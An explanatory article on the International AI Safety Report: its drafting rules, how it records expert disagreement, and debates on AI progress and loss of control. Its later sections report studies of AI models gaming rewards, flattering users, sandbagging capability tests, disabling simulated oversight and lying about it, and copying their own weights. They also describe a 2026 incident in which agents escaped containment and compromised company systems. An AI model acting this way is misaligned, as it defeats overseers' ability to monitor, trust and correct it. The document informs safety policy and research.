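# Expert disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

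## What is the report, and how does it record disagreement?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist for managing them. More than 30 countries and international organisations back it, including the European Union (EU), the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. The contributors disagree on several large questions, and they acknowledge this in the interim report and in both full editions.

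### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 report

The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where on 2 November 2023 the countries present agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science. The British government, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio's team would summarise existing research on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day, and identify priorities for further research, but would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The later editions also make no such recommendations; they describe ways of reducing risk and leave governments to decide how cautious to be.

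The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came six months later, in time for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. By autumn the organisers had concluded that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report, and they began to issue short supplements (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), dates from 15 October 2025 and covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, by Bengio and 68 co-authors (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025), dates from 25 November and covers technical safeguards and risk management.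 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second full edition in February 2026, with guidance from over 100 experts, for the AI Impact Summit in India.

A few terms recur in all of these texts. An AI model counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, also counts because those predictions are useful for many different tasks in biology. An AI system is the product that developers build around one or more models. In the interim report's example, the ChatGPT app is a system and GPT-4 is the model inside it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means much more capable AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Experts can therefore disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive and still agree on what today's general-purpose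 systems do.

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, and "scaling" means improving models by training them with more compute and more data. "Loss of control" means scenarios where people can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system, even when it is clearly causing harm.

### Who writes and who decides

The UK government published the basic rules on 1 February 2024 in its principles and procedures document, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair appoints a writing group of independent researchers, who draft the text, and a group of senior advisers, leading researchers who guide and review the drafting. Governments choose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the making of a report and comments on drafts. A secretariat, which the UK government hosts at its AI Safety Institute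 (since renamed the AI Security Institute), collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 report. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and the writers then sent a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". The panel, which no longer includes a United States nominee, gave "technical feedback only". Its members do not endorse any particular policy by taking part.

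When panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat first try to help them reach a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides without a vote, and no member has a veto. The UK government's rules give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, who is in the writing group, and the content, including the wording of the final version.

In a note to the interim report, Bengio explains that the team intentionally left private-sector representatives out of the first round to avoid conflicts of interest, though it cited company research and marked each such reference with an asterisk. He also invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next edition. Fourteen firms then reviewed the 2025 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 report, including OpenAI for the first time. The UK government's notice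 on the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, states that neither industry nor government influenced the content. The rules give the chair the final decision but do not require anyone to publish the reviewers' comments, so outsiders cannot check what a company asked for or what it got.

According to the disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions, the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual contributor or of any supporting government. In 2026 the wording became "does not necessarily represent", which is easier to reconcile with the chair's responsibility for every line. Under either wording, being listed as a contributor does not show that a person agrees with a given sentence. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton were senior advisers to all three editions, but this does not mean that either endorses the report's account of,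 for example, loss of control.

### How disagreement appears in the text

Under the UK government's rules, the report's writers should state clearly where consensus exists and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community".

The report's plainest way of recording disagreement is to attribute views to unnamed groups. Bengio's 2025 report says of losing control of AI within the next several years that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and that others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

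Elsewhere the writers identify the question behind a disagreement. In the interim report, Bengio traces the dispute over the pace of progress to whether rapid advances will require new research breakthroughs or only more scaling and refinement of existing techniques. Knowing the question helps readers see which evidence matters. For example, the case for needing breakthroughs would grow stronger if bigger models trained by familiar methods kept failing at reliability and factual accuracy. The same edition traces many disputes about risk to different expectations about what steps society will take, how well those steps will work, and how fast capabilities will advance.

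Lists of open questions and evidence gaps serve a different purpose from records of disagreement. The 2025 report lists questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help, such as how to measure advances reliably and what level of risk should trigger countermeasures. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues put evidence gaps into each section. On scams and fraud that use AI-generated content, for instance, they find well-documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. More measurement is more likely to fill this kind of gap than to settle a disagreement between experts who interpret the same data differently.

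Bengio also writes chair's notes under his own name. His note in the interim report explains choices of procedure and scope. His 2025 note covers test results for OpenAI's o3 model that came out after the writing period. In it, he says that many experts, himself included, had thought until recently that one of these results was out of reach. These documents rarely attribute an expectation to a named person.

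### The differing views annex

Under the rules, panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. This is the most formal way of recording disagreement, and it has been used once, in an appendix on page 86 of Bengio's interim report. Both entries there come from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, then at Science Foundation Ireland.

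Seoighe's first objection was to the report's tone, which he found "excessively negative". He granted that the text describes the future of AI as open. But he thought its language could suggest that the outlook for humanity is bleak whatever anyone does, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

In the second entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from a social as well as a technical point of view. He also wanted them to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the harm, and to discuss human rights assessments before developers build and deploy AI systems. He called the lack of such a discussion a significant omission. Part of his request fit poorly with the project's remit, since the interim report leaves out policy interventions.

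Neither entry disputes a scientific finding. The annex has no entries on the pace of progress or loss of control, although the interim text reports wide disagreement on both. The other 31 panel members may not have agreed with everything in the text, even though they recorded no objection. Some may have won their changes in earlier rounds, and some may have thought that a printed objection from a government's nominee was not worth the trouble. The rules let only panel members record objections this way. The writers and senior advisers, many of whom work on the disputed questions professionally, had no equivalent option.

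The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no such annex. The most likely explanation for 2025 is that nobody asked for one. The February 2024 procedures applied to that edition because they cover the first two publications, and the UK government confirms that the team followed them. The 2026 case is less clear. The procedures called for a review before any further report, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the panel last updated in July 2025, announces the second edition and still describes dissenting views as something the report can note. Neither the government's notices nor the opening pages of the two reports explain why the annex is missing.

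### The comparison with the climate panel

Bengio's blog post on the interim report, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes the project as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The UK government also credited IPCC best practice when it announced the rules. However, the report's method differs from the IPCC's in important ways.

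Government delegates approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted the report. Governments "accept" the full chapters without discussing them line by line (IPCC fact sheet, 2024). According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on what AI researchers could learn from the climate panel, the scientists can veto any edit that does not reflect the scientific consensus. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, observes that line-by-line approval makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the content.

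The AI report has no such procedure. Governments nominate panel members, the members comment, and the chair decides. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to any sentence in the report, but the process gives the report independence and speed. The IPCC has prepared six assessment reports in 37 years, whereas Bengio's teams published an interim report, two full reports and two updates between May 2024 and February 2026.

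The IPCC also tells its authors how to express certainty. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), they first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. From these ratings they can derive a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Where they can quantify the uncertainty, they use words with fixed meanings: "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. They must also include in the chapter text a "traceable account" of how they reached their judgment.

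The International AI Safety Report's rules set no scale linking likelihood words to numerical probabilities. Its executive summaries use words like "likely", "plausible" and "modest-likelihood" without giving numbers for them, although the 2026 report adds some outside forecasts and scenarios.

The IPCC has more ways of recording disagreement than the AI report does. In the AI report, a disagreement reaches the annex only if a panel member volunteers it. IPCC rules also require that differing views be recorded on request when consensus fails. In addition, the IPCC appoints review editors, who under the IPCC (2024) procedures must make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. IPCC authors write a response to every comment on the first two drafts, for later publication, according to a second IPCC (2024) fact sheet.

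### What "some experts" leaves out

The sentence on loss of control describes three groups of experts without naming them. A reader cannot tell whether the people who consider loss of control likely are a twentieth of the field or half of it. A reader also cannot tell who they are, whether they contributed to the report or belong only to the "wider expert community", or how sure they are. Nor can a reader follow a group from one page to the next. The experts who expect very rapid progress may be the same ones who fear losing control, in which case the two disputes are one, or they may be different people. These omissions matter to a government deciding how much to spend on a precaution.

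Describing the range of opinion, without counting how many contributors hold each view, may still be the most that the evidence allows. Governments picked some contributors and the chair picked others, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers, and a count of their views would misleadingly look like a measurement of the field. Bengio's interim report also states that scientific consensus on these risks is still forming, and that in many cases it therefore puts forward no confident view.

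The climate panel's experience offers some support for this. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down a private estimate before discussion starts. Keeping outlying opinions in the text at least avoids that mistake. Their method would not produce a probability for loss of control either. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they instruct authors to report only those two ratings.

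Even so, the ratings would help show why experts disagree. "Limited evidence, low agreement" means that experts are split because there is little to go on, while "robust evidence, low agreement" would suggest that they disagree about how to interpret a large body of results. "Some experts" could describe either case. The private estimates would help too, since the chair could publish their spread without naming anyone. The AI report's rules call for an explanation of where and why experts disagree, but don't mention how many disagree or how strongly.

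### The evidence dilemma and the narrower scope of 2026

Policymakers often have to decide before experts agree, a problem that Bengio's 2025 International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a risk may arrive before society is prepared, and it may then be too late to reduce the risk. The report gives the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. As a partial solution, it describes frameworks that commit developers in advance to specific safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears, or that require evidence of safety before a model is released.

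Bengio and colleagues argue that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so they restrict the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This edition drops the separate sections that the 2025 edition had on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental effects, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and adds one on risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues present the narrower report as a complement to broader assessments, including that of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

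The division of labour is sensible, but it moves the report further from part of what Seoighe asked for in 2024, since human rights and fairness are among the subjects it now leaves to others. The 2025 report listed bias and privacy violations among the well-established harms, whereas AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. An edition that drops those established harms and concentrates on the frontier will therefore contain proportionally more dispute, even if no expert has changed their mind since the year before.

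## What do the experts disagree about on the pace of AI progress?

Experts disagreed about whether general-purpose AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, as Bengio records in section 2.4 of the interim report. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. By May 2024, developers had for years been increasing the training compute of leading models about fourfold annually and their training data 2.5-fold, and scores had risen on most standard tests. The experts were all looking at the same history, but they disagreed about what the rising scores meant.

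### Is scaling enough?

The case for fast progress rests on "scaling laws", measured patterns in how models improve. As developers add data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model's error at predicting the next word falls by a predictable amount, and scores on broad tests of knowledge tend to rise. Some researchers think these gains included real advances in understanding and reasoning. If so, much more compute and perhaps some moderate new ideas could lead to AI that performs most cognitive tasks at or above a broadly human level.

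The sceptics reply that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks on which these systems depend, lacks parts of intelligence that more compute won't supply. These include causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to form abstractions from a few examples, and flexible "world models", which predict how a situation will unfold. They can point to odd failures. A model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of Germany may be unable to say who the ninth chancellor was. When researchers asked for a common phrase with a new ending, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to give the familiar ending. If the gaps are fundamental, progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable. Adapting a new method to infrastructure built for the old one could also take years.

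Much of this disagreement is about whether a high score shows reasoning or memorisation. In the 2025 report, Bengio gives evidence for both. Inserting obviously irrelevant sentences into primary-school maths problems cut the accuracy of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model by 17.5%, which is hard to explain if the model understood the problems. But AI systems had also reached medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science, on problems whose solutions were not in their training data. Bengio points out that the same model can both memorise and reason. This weakens the sceptics' argument, because failures can show that a model reasons unreliably without showing that it doesn't reason at all.

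### Do new abilities arrive without warning?

Experts also disagree about "emergent" abilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. For example, language models above a certain size could add large numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step, though nobody had programmed them to. Harmful abilities might also appear this way.

Some researchers think the jump is partly an effect of scoring. If a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score 59%. Steady improvement in the skill therefore produces a jump in the score. Bengio cites research in which some abilities appeared to improve more gradually and predictably under continuous measures.

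The argument about emergent abilities continued in both later editions. By 2025 it was partly about definitions, since some researchers call an ability emergent even if it appears gradually. In practice, governments need to know whether anyone can predict an ability before it matters. A measure that shows smoother progress helps only if someone knows in advance which measure to track.

### Limits on data, energy, chips and money

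An expert who trusts scaling can still expect a slowdown if developers run out of something. In the interim report, Bengio lists four candidates:

- **Data:** High-quality online text could run short by 2030. Training on the same text four times is worth roughly as much as having four times the text, but further repeats help less.
- **Energy:** One company had bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Growth at the current pace would outrun that within a few years.
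- **Chips:** A new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build.
- **Money:** The largest technology companies had the cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, but going further would be harder to finance.

Later editions are more confident that physical limits will allow much larger training runs by 2030. The January 2025 edition cites an analysis that found runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's technically feasible by then. The 2026 edition keeps that conclusion, even though its estimate of the power needed for the largest run of 2030 has risen from 1–5 gigawatts to 4–16. Most of the disagreement about physical limits now concerns the years after 2030.

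Experts still disagree about whether investors will keep paying for larger training runs. The compute for a frontier training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Continued investment depends on whether bigger models are worth more to customers, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) discuss GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. Users who compared answers on the LMArena website did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, which was probably much smaller and cost a fifteenth as much per word of output. They didn't prefer the later GPT-5 to GPT-4o either, although GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a competition mathematics test and GPT-4o scored 42%. Some experts consulted by Hobbs and colleagues suggested that many users never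 ask the kinds of questions that the newer models answer better.

### The compute projection for the end of 2026

The interim report makes one projection specific enough to check. Bengio wrote that if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. A threefold efficiency gain means a developer needs a third of the compute for the same performance, so the two factors multiply. To match the performance of the largest run of late 2026, a developer using the old methods would need between 120 (40 × 3) and 2,000 (100 × 20) times the compute of the largest 2023 run.

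The ranges follow from the growth rates in the same edition. Over the roughly two and two-thirds years from May 2024 to the end of 2026, fourfold annual growth in compute compounds to a factor of about 40, and annual efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times compound to factors of about 3 to 19. This suggests that the real starting point was spring 2024, but the interim report describes the baseline inconsistently, as models "published in 2023" in the executive summary and models "currently published" in section 2.4. The difference matters little, since three full years of fourfold growth give 64, which is still within the range. The 2025 report has higher figures, roughly 100 for compute and 27 for efficiency, which multiply to 2,700.

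The largest 2023 model with a publicly reported figure, Inflection-2, was trained with 10²⁵ operations, so the projection implies training runs of between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. Bengio and colleagues use 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, in which the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. They put recent growth in training compute at about fivefold a year. One more year of that growth from 10²⁶ gives 5 × 10²⁶, which is inside the range.

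The compute part of the projection therefore looks about right, though developers often keep their compute figures secret, and outside estimates for such models can be wrong by a factor of five. The efficiency part is much harder to check. The main study of language models estimates a gain of about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. Over three years, that range compounds to a total gain of anywhere from 8-fold to 216-fold.

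The 2026 report gives two different figures for how much training compute will grow by 2030. The figure is 125-fold in the summary points and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text, which extrapolates the current trend. At fivefold growth a year, the first figure corresponds to three years of growth and the second to five.

### o3 and the turn to reasoning

The projection covers training only, and soon after the interim report much of the progress began to come from sources other than training. OpenAI released early results for o3 after writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024 but before the report was published in January. Bengio discusses these results in his chair's note. o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. He and many other experts had thought its result on ARC-AGI was out of reach. ARC-AGI tests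 whether a solver can work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples, and abstraction from limited data was on the sceptics' list of things that deep learning lacks.

Bengio took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He credited "inference scaling", letting a trained model use more compute on each problem, for example by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps. This makes answers more expensive, though the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that the cost could fall. He cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world tasks.

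Either side could cite o3 as support for its view. It was still a deep learning system, as the optimists would have predicted, but its gains came from both more compute and a new way of using it. None of the editions defines the line between a "moderate" innovation and a "breakthrough", so the original question has no clear answer in this case.

In the first Key Update, *Capabilities and Risk Implications* (October 2025), Bengio attributes the year's gains mainly to training models to reason step by step and to using more compute when they run, "rather than simply training larger models". Developers rewarded models for reaching correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Several models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On a set of software and reasoning tasks, the length of task that the best systems could complete with a 50%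 success rate rose within a year from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long the task takes a person.

The sceptics had new evidence too. One study found that reasoning models failed above a certain level of complexity even with enough compute. In another, performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. In simulated workplaces, the best agents completed under 40% of customer service tasks and 30% of the tasks at a small software firm. Bengio leaves open whether the models' "reasoning" is reasoning in any deeper sense. The workplace results matter more for forecasting than that question does, because they help show whether skill at checkable problems carries over to ordinary work.

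### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

Section 1.3 of the 2026 report, "Capabilities by 2030", describes what slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress would each look like, using four scenarios that the OECD developed in collaboration with Bengio and colleagues.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What could lead there | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make unreliable use of what they know and need close human support | Current methods hit fundamental limits, or investment drops sharply | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
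| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-scoped tasks of hours or days, still weak at learning new skills | Scaling yields smaller gains, and reasoning skills carry over poorly to new areas | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer under high-level direction | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome weaknesses such as learning on the job | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
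| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own, though robots mostly still lag | Continued scaling, major new algorithms and AI systems that speed up AI research | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios from published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, with information up to October 2025. They assign no probabilities, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace. Those experts included Bengio and six of his report's senior advisers, Stuart Russell among them, so the scenarios are not an independent check on the report. The scenarios do make the disagreement more concrete than a vague phrase like "rapid progress", because they describe things people can check for in 2030, such as a system that does a month of professional work.

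The probabilities come from forecasting studies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make new forecasts every month. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of highly accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Bengio and colleagues cite the panel's median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also report an even chance that models will reach 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

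In a separate pilot study they cite, the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would speed up enough for advances like those of 2018 to 2024 to take two years instead of six. The median superforecaster gave 8%. The estimate, apparently the superforecasters', rose to 18% if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

In a newer survey from April and May 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost. If AGI does come, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by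 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates show how unsure a typical expert is, but not how far experts differ from each other, which the phrase "some experts" in the International AI Safety Report also leaves out.

Surveys like this are also easy to misread. An earlier question asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. The institute at first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone can expect 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" without thinking rapid progress is 23% likely. titotal explained the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. The FrontierMath and electricity medians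 come from other questions.

### How the recorded views have held up

In May 2024, Bengio reported that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed it still could not solve maths and science problems that need "novel insight". But the 2026 report also has evidence that this was already changing, because some AI systems had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. Bengio and colleagues add, however, that such advances often depend less on the power of the latest models than on how developers build them into a larger system.

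The best models' scores on FrontierMath also rose, from under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024 to about 25% with GPT-5. These gains are weaker evidence of new ideas than the algorithms are, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

Progress in software was faster than forecasters expected. The 2026 report said AI agents could complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, succeeding 80% of the time. It projected tasks of several hours by 2027 if the length kept doubling every seven months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation group METR estimated on 8 May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. GPT-5 had managed 26 minutes about nine months earlier, so the seven-month trend would have predicted only about an hour.

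The institute's survey was still open when that result came out. Its median expert expected models to handle 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected eight-hour tasks by 2028. Even at the old pace, models would go from three-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks by about March 2027. Both groups were therefore forecasting a slowdown, which had not yet begun.

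These results are strong evidence against the experts who thought in 2024 that a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, at least for the following two years. They also rule out the OECD's first scenario in its original form, in which capabilities stop improving after 2025. A later plateau is still possible, but a key finding of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is that capabilities will continue to increase.

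It is less clear what the results mean for open-ended work. Hobbs and colleagues expected reasoning training to work best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems and well-specified programs. METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. An expert can accept every result above and still doubt that these skills will carry over to law, management or laboratory science. Even if they do carry over, institutions may do more than capability to set the pace of AI's effects.

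Experts also still disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research. The answer largely determines whether progress merely continues to 2030 or accelerates. The 2026 report cites a benchmark on which AI agents beat human engineers at two-hour research tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. Agents are now becoming able to do longer tasks, but Bengio and colleagues name two obstacles that may remain: researchers often work towards ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model.

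## What do they disagree about on loss of control and other risks?

According to section 4.2.3 of the interim report, experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of May 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control because their capabilities were too limited. They disagreed sharply about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

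The concern is mainly about AI agents, systems that plan ahead and pursue goals with little human oversight. Bengio attributes the disagreement to two questions: whether developers will build sufficiently capable agents in the medium term, and whether researchers and governments will find ways to control them in time. The first question overlaps with the dispute over scaling, because someone who expects AI progress to stall can dismiss the risk without an opinion on whether a very capable agent would be safe.

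### The evidence in 2024

AI systems sometimes meet their objectives in ways that nobody intended. For example, widely used language models got more positive feedback by adjusting their stated opinions to match the user's, regardless of the truth. There were signs that this "gaming" becomes more common as systems improve, because a more capable system can find more ways to reach an objective. This shows that training can reward something other than what developers want, although flattering a user is far less serious than escaping human control.

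A more theoretical argument comes from mathematical models of idealised agents that have a goal and plan well. In many of these models, the agent gathers resources, interferes with oversight and avoids being shut down, because these steps help it achieve almost any goal. In the 2025 report, Bengio quotes one researcher's remark, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", about an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

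Most of this research assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random. This is a serious weakness because developers have a lot of influence over what their systems learn to pursue. A proof that most possible goals lead to power-seeking is therefore little evidence about the goals that training produces. Bengio also cites philosophical arguments that even a random goal might not lead to all of these behaviours. One mathematical result and some early experiments supported the concern under more realistic conditions, but only weakly.

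Other evidence was reassuring. Some of the more capable recent systems had been easier to control than their predecessors because developers had better tools for training and oversight. These systems were also less likely to behave incoherently in situations unlike their training data. Bengio concluded that it was unclear whether more advanced systems would be easier or harder to control.

Permanently losing control of an AI system would not necessarily be catastrophic, either. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

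The dispute was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control is, or when the relevant capabilities might arrive. They could not estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because there is no record of past AI takeovers. Bengio writes that expert opinion can offer some guidance when research is this limited, but cannot replace research.

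### How the wording changed

Section 2.2.3 of the 2025 report and section 2.2.2 of the 2026 report cover the same subject. The changes in wording are small, but some matter.

| | Interim report (2024) | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loss of control means | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
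| Systems of the day | Broad agreement that they pose no significant risk | Experts agree that they pose no meaningful risk of actively undermining control | Early signs of relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control |
| Views on future systems | Implausible, likely, or low-likelihood but severe | Implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention given the severity |

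The middle group's estimate changed from "low" to "modest" between the first two editions. Neither word has a number attached, so readers can't tell whether these experts had become more worried or the writers had only chosen a different word.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reduced the three groups to two. They now group an expert who thinks loss of control is 60% likely with one who thinks it is 2% likely but worries because the harm would be so great. This loses information, since the two might support very different policies.

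The 2026 edition does explain the sceptics' reasons better. Some argue that AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for loss of control, and others that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues trace the overall disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The 2025 edition concentrated on the first two and treated deployment mostly as a factor in how capable a system would need to be.

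The discussion of loss of control also narrowed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Bengio distinguished "active" loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, where people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast or complex to oversee, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The 2026 section mentions the passive kind only in a footnote, which refers readers to a separate section on human autonomy. The latest account of the disagreement therefore gives less space to experts who mainly fear that people will gradually become dependent on AI.

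The writers became firmer about the need for preparation. In 2024, Bengio wrote that it was unclear whether solving the problem would take many years of preparatory work, but both later editions warn that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation".

Every edition through February 2026 held that existing systems could not cause loss of control, and none gave a probability that future systems would.

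### From mathematics to experiments

The evidence changed more than the wording did. The 2025 edition still discusses the mathematical models but adds the deeper objection that they assume an AI system has "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in general-purpose AI. The 2026 section leaves out the mathematical models and relies on experiments.

Some of the experiments show how training can go wrong. In one study from the 2025 edition, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, often with fake quotations that the raters believed were real. In another, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

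These systems were not hiding anything, but a more capable one might. Bengio compares this to a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off the sofa only when the owner is home. An AI system that can tell when people are watching could likewise learn to behave well only then, and its good behaviour in tests would be little evidence of how it behaves unwatched. In 2025 this was mostly theoretical.

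By 2026 there was more evidence for it. Leading models regularly recognised that they were being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

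How worrying this is depends partly on how artificial the experiments were. A model that disables oversight after a researcher tells it to succeed at all costs has, in a sense, followed instructions. Bengio and colleagues add that models in these experiments usually failed in basic ways or got caught. To cause loss of control, an AI system would have to combine several of these abilities over long periods in the real world, which the systems of early 2026 could not do. But if models can recognise tests, good test results are less reassuring than they used to be.

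### The incident of summer 2026

A real incident soon added to the laboratory evidence. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past restrictions meant to contain them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September, examines the incident. It is the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs.

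Researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. These closely match the three factors in the 2026 report. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), all three occurred together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory.

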